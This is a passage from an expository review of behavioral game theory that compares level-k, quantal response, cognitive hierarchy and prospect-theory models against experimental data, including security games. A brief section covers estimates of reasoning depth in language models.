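An earlier version, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), lists the errors behind these scores. The average squared error was 0.0875 for guessing, 0.0073 for the network and 0.0218 for the model of level-1 players with noise and risk aversion. The level-1 model therefore reduces the error from guessing by 0.0657, which is 82% of the network's reduction of 0.0802. The published scores average this figure with a similar one based on R², which measures how closely the predictions follow the differences between games.

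The network's accuracy is a sensible estimate of the best any model could do. Only about 39 people played each game, so the observed shares partly reflect who happened to take part. By a rough calculation, this sampling noise accounts for more than half of the network's remaining error, and no model could remove it.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
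| Level 2 with the same, plus separate beliefs about others' noise | 86% |
| Level 1 with risk aversion, own noise varies by game | 91% |
| Level 2 with risk aversion, own noise and beliefs about others' noise vary by game | 96% |
| As above, and the mix of levels also varies by game | 97% |

Even 22% overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts first-time play, because the score uses only R². In the earlier version, the squared error of Nash equilibrium was nearly twice that of guessing. Nash predictions are often close to 0% or 100%, which produces large errors when people's choices are more evenly divided.

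The earlier version also includes QRE, which did about as well as level 2. Both scored 86% with risk aversion and separate beliefs about others' noise. When both kinds of noise could vary between games, QRE scored 95% and level 2 scored 96%. These data therefore provide little evidence on whether players reason in a few steps or reach an equilibrium. The two models often make the same prediction because players have only two actions, one of which is often dominant. Wright and Leyton-Brown's games, most of which had three actions, were better suited to distinguishing the models.

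Both studies found that players seem to expect too much noise in others' choices. In Zhu and colleagues' model with game-dependent noise, players were on average more than eight times as precise as they thought their opponents were. As with quantal level-k, players may really misjudge their opponents, or the estimate may reflect the presence of some opponents who choose at random.

### What makes a game complex?

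The largest improvement came from letting a player's own precision differ between games. In the models with game-dependent noise, a neural network sets the precision from the payoffs, and the logit rule then turns expected payoffs into choices as usual. This flexibility makes the models harder to refute, but Zhu and colleagues tested them on unseen games, so their high scores don't just reflect a better fit to known data.

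To learn what the network had picked up, they looked for features of the payoffs that go with low precision and combined them into an index of complexity. People chose more noisily when:

- no equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff;
- it took more steps of best response to reach a stable choice;
- the payoffs varied more or included larger amounts;
- the player's highest payoff exceeded the opponent's by more;
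- the two actions were harder to compare.

The last of these, excess dissimilarity, is the average size of the gap between the two actions' payoffs, regardless of which is higher, minus the gap between their average payoffs. In the original stag hunt, Stag pays 4 more than Hare if the partner chooses Stag and 2 less if the partner chooses Hare. The average gap is 3, and Stag's average payoff is 1 higher than Hare's, so the excess dissimilarity is 2. If one action dominates the other, the measure is zero because there is no trade-off between a gain in one case and a loss in another.

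A second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 people supported the index. People took longer over games with a higher score and were less sure that they had chosen well, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24. The features explain about a third of the variation in precision between games, so the network evidently responds to much else.

These results suggest a limit on any model with a single λ. When two games offer the same advantage from choosing correctly, people will make more mistakes in the one where that advantage is harder to see, but the logit rule predicts the same rate of mistakes in both. A λ estimated from simple games will therefore tend to predict too few mistakes in complicated ones.

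### Fitting the same models to language models

Some researchers have fitted these models to the choices of AI language models. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested four openly available systems on all 144 two-player, two-action games that differ in how the players rank the outcomes. Under quantal level-k, three had estimated levels near 1, as did people who had played the same games. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which works through a problem before answering, had an estimated level of 2.07 and chose more consistently. Ferraz and colleagues caution that this estimate describes the system's choices, not how it arrives at them. Cognitive hierarchy predicted GPT-OSS's choices marginally better than quantal level-k did. Teo (2026), in the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, likewise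 concludes that larger versions of Qwen 2.5 play at higher levels.

Such estimates require games in which players at different levels make different choices. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that many standard games don't meet this condition. In one negotiation game from earlier work, a level-2 player makes the same demand as a level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar designed four games with a different best choice at each of ten levels and tested four newer systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the systems generally chose the right response, even at high levels. When they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past choices, accuracy fell sharply. Most errors came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, not from miscalculating a best response.

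### Prospect theory was not in the running

None of the three studies of human play tested cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Wright and Leyton-Brown included no model with loss aversion or probability weighting, and their data were not ideal for testing one. Five of the ten experiments, which supplied 44% of the choices, paid people in chances to win a fixed prize. Paying people this way can make CPT players choose the same way as expected-utility players, as with Dal Bó and colleagues' lottery tickets.

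Zhu and colleagues used only payoffs from 1 to 50 cents and allowed for ordinary risk aversion with the utility function U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α. This function makes each extra cent worth less than the one before. Adding risk aversion raised the completeness of the noisy level-1 model from 77.5% to 82%, so players' attitudes to risk matter. But this model has no reference point and does not distort probabilities.

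Fudenberg and Liang rejected loss aversion as an explanation for the safe choices in their data because every payoff was a gain. That reasoning holds if players measure gains and losses from zero, but a player who expects to earn about 40 could experience a payoff of zero as a loss.

Probability weighting could also influence choices. With the 1992 parameters, a level-1 player gives the worst of three equally likely gains 49% of the weight, the middle one 18% and the best one 34%. In the game where 81% of people chose the safer action, the risky action's average payoff is 21% higher, but its value under CPT is 5% higher. About half of the drop from 21% to 5% comes from the weights. The exponent that Fudenberg and Liang estimated may therefore reflect distorted probabilities as well as diminishing value.

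## Does prospect theory or noise better explain risky choices in games?

In a security game, a defender decides how often to guard each of several targets, and an attacker sees these probabilities before choosing one target. Airport police in Los Angeles and the US Coast Guard have used such games to plan patrols. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) points out that level-k reasoning plays no part here, because an attacker who can see the probabilities doesn't need to guess what the defender is thinking. The attacker is choosing between gambles, so these games allow a direct comparison of prospect theory and noise.

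### Eight gates and three guards

Yang and colleagues modeled their online game on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three guards protect eight gates, and the player tries to open one. For each gate, the player sees the chance x of meeting a guard, the reward R for getting through and the penalty P for getting caught. The expected payoff from a gate is xP + (1 − x)R.

One gate is guarded 59% of the time and has a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, so trying it earns 1.5 on average. Under prospect theory, with the published parameters Yang and colleagues used, trying it is worth about −0.5, because losing 3 feels almost as bad as winning 8 feels good.

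A more accurate model of the attacker should lead to a better defense, so Yang and colleagues computed defenses against different kinds of attacker and tested them on people. They first collected data from 80 people, who each played 35 games. To fit prospect theory, they tried 320,000 combinations of parameters and kept the one whose predicted gate people chose most often. Its loss aversion was 2.2, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. For quantal response, they estimated a precision of 0.55 per point by maximum likelihood, and they also tried 0.76, an estimate from older data. The first version of the contest, *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), had not fitted prospect theory to people's choices this way.

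New participants then faced ten defenses for each of seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 people playing each combination. Each received 50 cents plus one cent per point and learned their results only at the end. The table gives the defender's average payoff for the first set, calculated from the choices Yang and colleagues list.

| What the defense assumes about the attacker | Defender's average payoff |
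|---|---|
| Maximizes expected payoff without error | −1.59 |
| Follows prospect theory, fitted parameters | −1.05 |
| Follows prospect theory, published parameters | −0.76 |
| Picks whichever gate is worst for the defender | −0.55 |
| Follows prospect theory within a margin of error | −0.20 |
| Responds noisily to expected payoffs, λ = 0.76 | 0.21 |

The other payoff sets gave similar results. The quantal response defenses did significantly better than the perfect-rationality defense in six of the seven sets. They beat prospect theory with published parameters in all seven, though in one set the advantage was significant only at the 10% level for λ = 0.76. They also beat prospect theory with fitted parameters in all seven, significantly in six. Their advantage over the version with published parameters and a margin of error was significant in only four.

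### Why did the prospect-theory defense fail?

A defense designed for a perfectly rational attacker leaves several gates equally attractive and relies on the attacker to break the tie in the defender's favor. In the first payoff set, all eight gates had an expected payoff of about 1.7 for the attacker. The defender wanted the attacker to choose gate 6, which had a guard 59% of the time, but only 23% of people did. Another 36% chose gate 8, which had a guard only 7% of the time, and the defender lost an average of 4 points on each of those attacks.

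A defense against an attacker who exactly maximizes prospect-theory value has the same weakness, since it also assumes the attacker will always choose the predicted gate, even when another is almost as good. Yang and colleagues gave prospect theory no logit noise, so their experiment mainly compares a model with noise to models without it. Adding a margin of error, which protects the defender against attacks on any gate almost as good for the attacker as the best one, closed much of the gap.

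Prospect theory may explain some choices better than expected payoffs do. When all eight gates have equal expected payoffs, quantal response predicts that each will attract 12.5% of people. Prospect theory with the published parameters ranks gate 8 first and gate 6 second, and these were the two most popular choices. With logit noise of precision 1 added to these values, it predicts 38% for gate 8 and 24% for gate 6, close to the observed 36% and 23%. This one success does not settle the question, because the same formula predicts less well than ordinary quantal response when people face the defense designed for quantal response.

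Yang and colleagues also compared each model's most likely gate with people's choices, which reduces the advantage of a noisy model. Across the 70 games in the main experiment, 33% of choices matched the gate with the highest expected payoff and 29% matched prospect theory's prediction, whichever parameters the researchers used. Prospect theory did slightly worse by this measure too, but by much less than the gap between the defenses suggests.

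### What was missing from the noise model?

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, questioned whether defenders should model attackers at all. Their method, MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker doesn't choose his best gate. If the attacker gives up one point of expected payoff by choosing another gate, the defender loses at most one point too. The defender does not need to know how likely the attacker is to make this mistake.

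Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal response defense on 100 new sets of payoffs. MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in six. A statistical test also rejected quantal response as a description of people's choices in 83 of the 100. When they estimated λ separately for 15 of the sets where MATCH had won, the values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. With these new estimates, MATCH was still significantly better in eight sets and never significantly worse.

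Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the logit rule but replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum:

U = w₁x + w₂R + w₃P

Nguyen and colleagues call this model subjective-utility quantal response (SUQR). They estimated weights of −9.85 for the chance of meeting a guard, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points therefore reduces any gate's appeal as much as lowering its reward by 2.7 points. With expected payoffs, the same change matters more at a gate where more is at stake. Adding the features is a strange way to value a gamble, since a reward counts just as much when the attacker is almost certain to be caught. But it is easy to do, and they suggest that people may use simple rules like this. In a test on Pita and colleagues' payoff sets, SUQR was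 consistent with people's choices in 51% of the sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested an SUQR defense against MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs in each of four settings. The experts in the second row were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit.

| Attackers and game | SUQR significantly better | No clear difference | MATCH significantly better |
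|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| 27 intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were somewhat more precise than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. They were still far from perfectly rational. SUQR did better against them than the perfect-rationality defense in all 22 sets, and the difference was significant in 19.

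SUQR's success suggests that choices are noisy but the noise is not centered on expected payoffs. Cui and John (2014), in *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, tested whether ordinary attitudes to risk could explain this. They fitted nine models, all with noise, to three datasets covering more than 1,000 people. The model with noise around expected payoffs fitted worst in all three. Allowing for risk aversion or risk seeking helped, but less than giving extra weight to the least guarded gate. In the first dataset, risk attitude improved the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, by 24 points, and switching to the SUQR formula improved it by 366.

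The estimated attitude to risk also depended on the model. People appeared risk-averse when the model multiplied payoffs by probabilities and usually risk-seeking when it added the two. In two of the datasets, the defender's payoffs affected people's choices about as much as their own payoffs did, which neither prospect theory nor noise explains. None of the nine models included a separate parameter for loss aversion, so the study shows the limits of ordinary risk attitudes, not of prospect theory as a whole.

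### Why does the probability curve bend the wrong way?

Later studies added probability weighting to SUQR, using a formula that can bend in either direction:

f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones when γ is below 1, as in prospect theory, and do the reverse when γ is above 1.

In Abbasi, Short and colleagues' *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015), 167 people collected stars from six metro stations patrolled by two officers. A player who met an officer got no stars but was not penalized. In Kar, Fang and colleagues' *A Game of Thrones* (2015), players acted as poachers and chose one of 25 squares in a wildlife park with nine rangers. Both studies estimated a γ above 1. The table compares their curves with the 1992 weights for losses. Kar and colleagues' curve comes from one set of first-round choices.

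| Chance of meeting a guard | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, 1992 | 11% | 26% | 45% | 67% |
| Abbasi and colleagues | 3% | 27% | 77% | 97% |
| Kar and colleagues | 1% | 12% | 55% | 92% |

In the metro game, a small chance of meeting a guard hardly seems to have bothered these players, while an even chance deterred them almost as much as near certainty would.

The evidence that SUQR needs this curve is weaker in the metro game than in the poaching game. In the metro game, Abbasi and colleagues' best model predicted new choices significantly better than ordinary quantal response, but not significantly better than any version of SUQR without the curve (p ≥ 0.16). In the poaching game, the weights estimated for SUQR without the curve absurdly implied that players preferred squares with more rangers and smaller rewards. Adding the curve made the weight on rangers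 negative, as it should be.

These strange weights may come partly from the design of the experiment. In the first round, the program set the patrols to limit the worst possible loss of animals, so squares with more animals had more rangers. When two features rise and fall together, their effects are hard to separate statistically, and the curve's shape may compensate for this. The curve kept its shape in later rounds, but the patrols in those rounds also depended on where the animals were.

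The way the odds were displayed could also have affected players' choices. In the poaching game, a map colored each square from green to red, with more red for a higher chance of meeting a ranger, and players could select a square to see the exact chance. Someone choosing mainly by color might treat all the green squares as safe and all the red ones as hopeless, which would produce a curve of this shape. The metro game showed percentages along with red bars. Tversky and Kahneman's students compared one gamble at a time with sure amounts. Showing the same squares with and without colors would test this explanation.

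Experience may also help explain the reversed curve, because people who learn odds from their own results may pay little attention to rare events. But experience cannot fully explain it, since the curve already appeared in the first round of the poaching game.

The form of the model may also affect the curve's shape. In prospect theory, the weighted probability multiplies the value of an outcome, while in SUQR it is one term in a sum. Abbasi and colleagues also fitted a model that multiplies rewards by weighted probabilities, and its γ was 0.6, in the usual prospect-theory direction. But *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), an extended study of the poaching game, tried a utility function based on prospect theory and still found the reversed curve, so adding instead of multiplying does not fully explain the reversal in that game. The prospect-theory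 function also predicted choices less well than the weighted sum.

### Does noise need help from risk preferences?

In matching pennies, which has only a mixed equilibrium, noise explains why players choose an action more often when its prize rises, while prospect theory with exact best responses does not. But a model with noise alone predicts too large an effect in repeated play, which is why Goeree, Holt and Palfrey added risk aversion to quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

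In one version, the row player gets 9 if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Goeree and colleagues' estimates make utility roughly proportional to the square root of money, so a payoff of 9 is worth only three times as much as a payoff of 1. Without noise, the column player would have to choose the first action 25% of the time to keep the row player indifferent, compared with 10% if the row player cared only about average payoffs. The estimates were similar across several games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices, so risk aversion seems to be more than a convenient way to improve the fit.

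Cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters moves the column player's share the other way, from 10% to about 4%, as it did in the game with the $3.20 prize. QRE needed a correction that makes the large prize less tempting, but overweighting small chances makes it more tempting.

Loss aversion might be more useful. In 2008, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura compared QRE with several alternatives in 12 games with mixed equilibria, each played for 200 rounds. One alternative was impulse balance, in which players look back after each round and feel an impulse toward the other action if it would have paid more. The impulse's strength is the payoff they missed, with losses counted double. In equilibrium, each player's impulses toward the two actions are equal on average.

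The reference point is the highest payoff that a player can guarantee with a single action. In the first of the 12 games, the row player can guarantee 9 by choosing Bottom:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Bottom | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

A row player who chooses Top against Right gets 0 instead of 10. Nine of the 10 missed points are a loss and count double, so the impulse toward Bottom is 19. A row player who chooses Bottom against Left misses only one point, which is a gain, so the impulse toward Top is 1. The column player can guarantee 8 and never gets less, so there are no losses to double, and the impulses are 10 toward Right after Top and 1 toward Left after Bottom.

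| | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9% | 91% |
| Impulse balance, losses not doubled | 9% | 50% |
| Impulse balance | 7% | 58% |
| Observed | 8% | 69% |

Counting losses double moves the prediction for Left toward the observed share. Across all 12 games, Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, QRE second to last and Nash equilibrium last.

Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree reanalyzed the data in 2011 and found errors in the original calculations. After they corrected these, Nash equilibrium still fitted worst, but QRE, impulse balance and the other two alternatives did about equally well. They also pointed out that only impulse balance had loss aversion built in. In data from other experiments, the rival models outperformed impulse balance once they included loss aversion too. That comparison is fairer than the one in the security games because it adds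 loss aversion to the noise model instead of testing one against the other. The result suggests that noise and loss aversion each explain some behavior that the other doesn't.

### What would a fair test need?

Both models should include noise, and researchers should estimate its size in the same way for each. Otherwise the model without noise will lose the comparison whenever people make mistakes, even if it describes their preferences better. Ideally, a single model would contain both expected payoffs and prospect theory as special cases, so that researchers could measure how much each added feature improves predictions for new games.

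The test also needs real losses. Abbasi and colleagues' players could not lose stars, and Pita and colleagues did not make anyone pay back a negative total. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a penalty cost a player a cent, but a player expecting a bonus of more than a dollar may have seen this as winning slightly less. Selten and Chmura's games had losses only relative to a reference point the researchers had chosen. People may be more likely to feel a loss if they can lose money they earned in an earlier session and already regard as their own.

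Researchers need to set the reference point before they see the choices. If they pick it afterwards, loss aversion can explain too many results. One solution is to change which payoffs count as losses while keeping the differences between payoffs the same, as Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda did in stag hunts.

The same method would work with Yang and colleagues' gates. Adding 9 points to every reward and penalty in their first payoff set would remove all losses, and ordinary quantal response predicts that this would not change choices. With the published parameters and a fixed reference point of zero, prospect theory predicts that gate 6 would replace gate 8 as the most attractive gate. With a precision of 1, gate 8's predicted share would fall from 38% to 17%.

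## Can data tell the models apart?

A good fit is evidence for a model only if the model could have fitted badly. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) often fits experimental data well, and researchers usually count this in its favor. However, *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that QRE can match any choice frequencies in a single game, as long as every action has a positive probability and the researcher can choose the distribution of the errors freely.

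### How can QRE fit anything?

In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game with a $3.20 prize, row players chose Top 96% of the time and column players chose Left 16% of the time. Logit QRE cannot reproduce these frequencies at any value of its precision parameter, but QRE with other error distributions can.

When the column player chooses Left 16% of the time, Top's expected payoff is 11 cents higher than Bottom's. Suppose the row player overrates Bottom by 24 cents with probability 4% and underrates it by 1 cent otherwise, so that the errors average zero. The row player then chooses Bottom 4% of the time. For the column player, Right is 37 cents better than Left. If this player overrates Left by 42 cents with probability 16% and underrates it by 8 cents otherwise, Left's share is 16%. Each player is responding noisily to the other's actual play, so the observed frequencies are a QRE. The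 same method would have worked for any other frequencies.

The error distributions in this example differ between actions. Haile and colleagues show that giving every action the same distribution does not help if the errors can be correlated. Suppose the first action's error is spread evenly between −κ and κ. The second action's error is larger by δ, but if that would take it past κ, it wraps around and continues from −κ. Both errors are then spread evenly over the same range. If δ is larger than the first action's lead in expected payoff, the player takes the second action unless its error has wrapped around. The probability of this is 1 − δ/(2κ), which can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on κ, so a player can choose the worse action most of the time.

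Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit for QRE is informative only if the additional assumptions, such as independent logit errors, rule out enough other outcomes. They do not regard their theorem as a criticism of QRE itself.

### Which assumptions restore the limits?

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey developed regular QRE partly in response to an early draft of this result. Regular QRE requires players to choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the $3.20 game, the row player must choose Top more than half the time if Left's probability is above 12.5%, and the column player must choose Left more than half the time if Top's probability is below 50%. Both requirements hold only if Top is above 50% and Left is between 12.5% and 50%. These pairs make up 19% of all possible pairs of frequencies. The observed pair is among them, so the data are consistent with regular QRE, although they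 contradict logit QRE with a common precision.

Another approach is to keep the error distribution the same across games. Haile and colleagues prove that this has testable consequences even if the distribution is otherwise unrestricted. The test ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rise from one game to another, given how opponents actually play in each. The top-ranked action must be played at least as often in the second game as in the first. The same must hold for the combined frequency of the top two actions, the top three, and so on.

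Goeree and Holt's row players pass this test. Top's expected lead over Bottom was −5 cents with the 44-cent prize, −2 cents with the 80-cent prize and 11 cents with the $3.20 prize, and the share of row players choosing Top rose from 8% to 48% to 96%. But a fixed error distribution could fit these numbers only if row players were extraordinarily sensitive to a 3-cent difference. It remains more plausible that they misjudged their opponents.

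Haile and colleagues note that researchers applying QRE typically let the errors vary by estimating a new λ for each version of a game, which makes a good fit much easier to achieve. But holding λ fixed may be too strict if people make different errors when more is at stake. A milder test changes only the opponent's payoffs and assumes the player's own errors stay the same.

### How much freedom does level-k have?

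Level-k has a similar problem if the researcher can choose the share of players at each level. In the $3.20 game, with random level-0 players, the next few levels choose as follows:

| Level | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Top | Right |
| 3 | Bottom | Right |
| 4 | Bottom | Left |
| 5 | Top | Left |

These four levels cover every combination of actions, so some mix of them can reproduce any pair of frequencies. The cognitive hierarchy model prevents this by using a Poisson distribution, which sets the shares of all levels with one parameter. The logit formula restricts errors in much the same way.

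Researchers have further flexibility if they can choose the level-0 rule freely. In the stag hunt, a suitable rule can make either action the level-1 choice. This flexibility is limited in the guessing game with a target of two-thirds of the average, because level-0 players cannot average more than 100. A level-1 guess therefore cannot be above 66.7, a level-2 guess above 44.4 or a level-3 guess above 29.6, so a guess of 33 cannot be level 3.

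Cohen and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Cursed Rationalizability*. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated rounds of elimination, each of which removes every action that is not a best response to any belief about the remaining actions. Whatever level-0 players do, a level-k player's choice survives at least k rounds. In finite games the elimination eventually stops, so players at all sufficiently high levels choose rationalizable actions.

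Cohen and Li compare level-k players with "cursed" players, who know how often others take each action but ignore what those actions reveal about private information. This mistake can explain the winner's curse in auctions, where bidders overpay because they overlook that winning suggests they overestimated the item's value.

In one of Cohen and Li's examples, business conditions are good with a probability of 75% and bad otherwise. Ann knows which they are and joins a venture only if they are good. Ben doesn't know, and must decide whether to join. If he joins, he gets 1 if Ann joins too. If she stays out, he loses 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. If he stays out, he gets nothing.

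Since Ann stays out only when conditions are bad, joining is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5 to Ben. If he is cursed, he correctly expects Ann to stay out 25% of the time but thinks her absence is unrelated to the conditions. He therefore expects to lose only 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 on average when she is absent. Joining then seems worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, so he joins.

At level 1, Ben joins only if he expects a level-0 Ann to join at least two-thirds of the time regardless of conditions. He therefore stays out under the usual assumption that level-0 players choose at random. At level 2 and above, he stays out whatever level-0 players do, because he expects Ann to join only when conditions are good. A cursed Ben joins however many steps of reasoning he takes.

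This difference is useful only if researchers have independent evidence of how far people reason. Cohen and Li show that in two-player games, a population of level-1 players with suitable beliefs about level 0 can reproduce any behavior that cursed reasoning allows. Comparing the two theories also requires a game with private information, so an ordinary stag hunt cannot separate them.

### How much does each model rule out?

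The reference point gives researchers the most freedom in fitting cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to data. Moving it can change whether a hunter in the original stag hunt prefers Stag or Hare against a random partner, so a researcher who picks it after seeing the hunter's choice can explain either one.

CPT rules out some behavior no matter where the reference point is fixed. For example, CPT players who care only about their own payoffs never cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always pays more. Level-k players above level 0 don't cooperate either. Under QRE, players can cooperate by mistake, but in regular QRE they do so less than half the time.

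The number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's flexibility, since a single parameter can sometimes fit almost anything. Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang proposed a direct measure in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, first circulated in 2020. They generate many artificial data sets at random, subject to basic requirements such as people preferring more money to less, and fit the model to each one. Its restrictiveness is

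restrictiveness = average error of the model / average error of a simple baseline

A score of 0 means the model can fit any of the artificial data, and a score of 1 means it never does better than the baseline.

Suppose the artificial data are shares of players choosing Stag in the original stag hunt, drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, and the baseline always predicts 50%. With a suitable λ, the principal branch of logit QRE can match any share above 50%, but it does no better than the baseline on shares below that. Its average squared error is half the baseline's, so its restrictiveness is 0.5. If the same λ must also fit a second share, from the version where a hare is worth 3, restrictiveness rises to 0.75. QRE with unrestricted errors has a restrictiveness of 0 in both cases.

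The cognitive hierarchy model, with τ free, scores exactly the same as logit QRE because the two can produce the same pairs of shares. For example, τ = 0.3 and λ = 0.3 both give 63% Stag when a hare is worth 1 and 37% when it is worth 3. No amount of data on these shares could distinguish the models. Data from a third version, with a hare worth 1.9, could distinguish them because the cognitive hierarchy model still predicts 63% Stag while QRE predicts 51%.

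Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found that CPT could fit a wide range of artificial data on simple lotteries with only a few parameters, while the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model was much more restrictive for first-time play. These results can't rank the models because the two kinds of data are too different. High restrictiveness alone also doesn't make a model good, since a model that always predicts 50% would get the highest score. The best models rule out most artificial data but still fit real choices well.

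### Models that contain the others

Researchers can also compare models by building a larger one that contains them. Rogers and colleagues do this by letting players in a QRE differ in precision. In one version, everyone knows how precision is distributed in the population. In another, each player is unaware of anyone whose precision is above a limit that depends on the player's own, but knows the correct relative proportions of everyone below it.

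The second version has the cognitive hierarchy as a limiting case. Suppose the possible precisions are 0, s, 2s, 3s and so on, the shares of players at each level follow a Poisson distribution, and players are aware only of those with lower precision than their own. Players with precision 0 choose at random. Those with precision s respond noisily to them, those with precision 2s respond noisily to a mixture of the first two groups, and so on. As s grows without limit, everyone above the bottom group best responds, and the model becomes the ordinary cognitive hierarchy. At lower values of s, players who take more steps of reasoning are also more precise.

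Rogers and colleagues tested these models on 74 students from Caltech and UCLA, who played each of 17 games once. The table shows how much each model improves on random guessing, measured by log-likelihood, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

| Model | New parameters for each game | Same parameters for all games |
|---|---|---|
| QRE | 71% | 50% |
| QRE with varying precision, correct beliefs | 72% | 53% |
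| Cognitive hierarchy | 82% | 33% |
| QRE with varying precision, others underestimated | 86% | 60% |

The cognitive hierarchy does much better than QRE when τ can change from game to game, but the estimates of τ then range from 0 to 13.9. With a single τ for all games, it ranks last. Letting precision vary across players helps QRE very little when their beliefs about each other are correct. The version where players underestimate others' precision does better with the same number of parameters, which suggests that mistaken beliefs matter more than differences in precision.

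Some of the games show why the models fail. In one, 63% of students chose an equilibrium action that players never reach if they start from random play and best respond step by step. QRE predicted 64%, while the cognitive hierarchy could do no better than random choice. In a version of matching pennies where each player had two identical copies of one action, row players chose their other action 78% of the time. The cognitive hierarchy predicted 73%, while QRE, which gives too much weight to duplicated actions, predicted 51%.

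Students also played 25 rounds of a betting game in which players had different information about who would win. Players who knew that accepting the bet would lose them money accepted it only 5.5% of the time. QRE predicted 12.9%, and the cognitive hierarchy model predicted 2.3%. The version of QRE in which players underestimate their opponents predicted 4.8% and fitted the whole game best.

Evans and Prokopenko derive a similar combination from information costs, which also give the logit rule for a single choice. In their quantal hierarchy model, players think through a chain of responses, with precision βγᵏ at depth k, where γ is between 0 and 1. With β = 4 and γ = 1/2, a player with precision 4 responds to an imagined opponent with precision 2, who responds to one with precision 1, and so on. The chain ends when precision is so low that choices are practically random. If γ is 1, players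 think others are as precise as themselves, and the model becomes a form of logit QRE. A γ below 1 limits how far players can usefully reason, as in level-k.

Evans and Prokopenko fitted five models to data from market entry, guessing, centipede and bargaining games, then tested them on choices they had left out. The quantal hierarchy had the best average rank at 1.37, followed by QRE at 1.75, cognitive hierarchy at 3.2, level-k at 4.12 and Nash equilibrium at 4.55, but QRE did better than the quantal hierarchy in five of the six guessing-game data sets. Level-k was unlikely to do well because this version put everyone at the same level and allowed no errors. The left-out choices came from the same games as those used for fitting, so the test does not show whether β and γ carry over to new games.

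### Are the mistakes in beliefs or in choices?

Someone who chooses the wrong action may have misjudged the opponent or made a mistake when choosing. *Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) models the first possibility with players who best respond exactly, but to beliefs that vary randomly around opponents' actual behavior. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2019) reports that this model allows the same choice frequencies as regular QRE in matching pennies games. Choice frequencies from one such game therefore cannot show whether the noise is in beliefs or in choices. Data from other games can, because players with noisy beliefs never choose dominated actions, and rescaling their payoffs does not change their behavior.

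Experimenters can also ask players what they expect their opponents to do. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker did this in 2008 with 14 two-player games with three actions per player. On average, players failed to best respond to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing an action. This is hard to reconcile with level-k, because the same person could state a level-2 player's beliefs and then choose like a level-1 player.

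Friedman and Ward studied a family of matching pennies games. The row player gets X points if the players choose Up and Left, 20 if they choose Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. The column player gets 20 points whenever the row player gets nothing. Each point gives a 1% chance of winning $10. When X is 80, regular QRE allows 15% of all pairs of choice frequencies. If beliefs and choices can both be noisy, this rises to 51%, so choices alone would be a weak test.

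In the main treatment, 110 students first chose actions for 20 rounds. In each of the next 40 rounds, they stated how likely a randomly selected student in the other role was to have chosen a given action in the first part, then chose an action themselves. The payment rule made it best to answer honestly. Six versions of the game, with X from 1 to 80, each appeared five times in the second part. Students received no feedback until the end.

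Beliefs were noisy. When a student stated a belief about the same game five times, the highest and lowest answers differed by more than 20 percentage points on average. The students learned nothing about others' choices between answers, and they were always asked about choices that had already been made.

Row players best responded to their own stated beliefs 64% of the time, and column players 85%. For some beliefs, row players more often chose the action with the lower expected payoff, which was also the one more likely to pay something. This looks like risk aversion, even though the students were playing for chances to win a prize, as were some of Dal Bó and colleagues' stag hunt players. Paying people this way may not remove all effects of risk attitudes.

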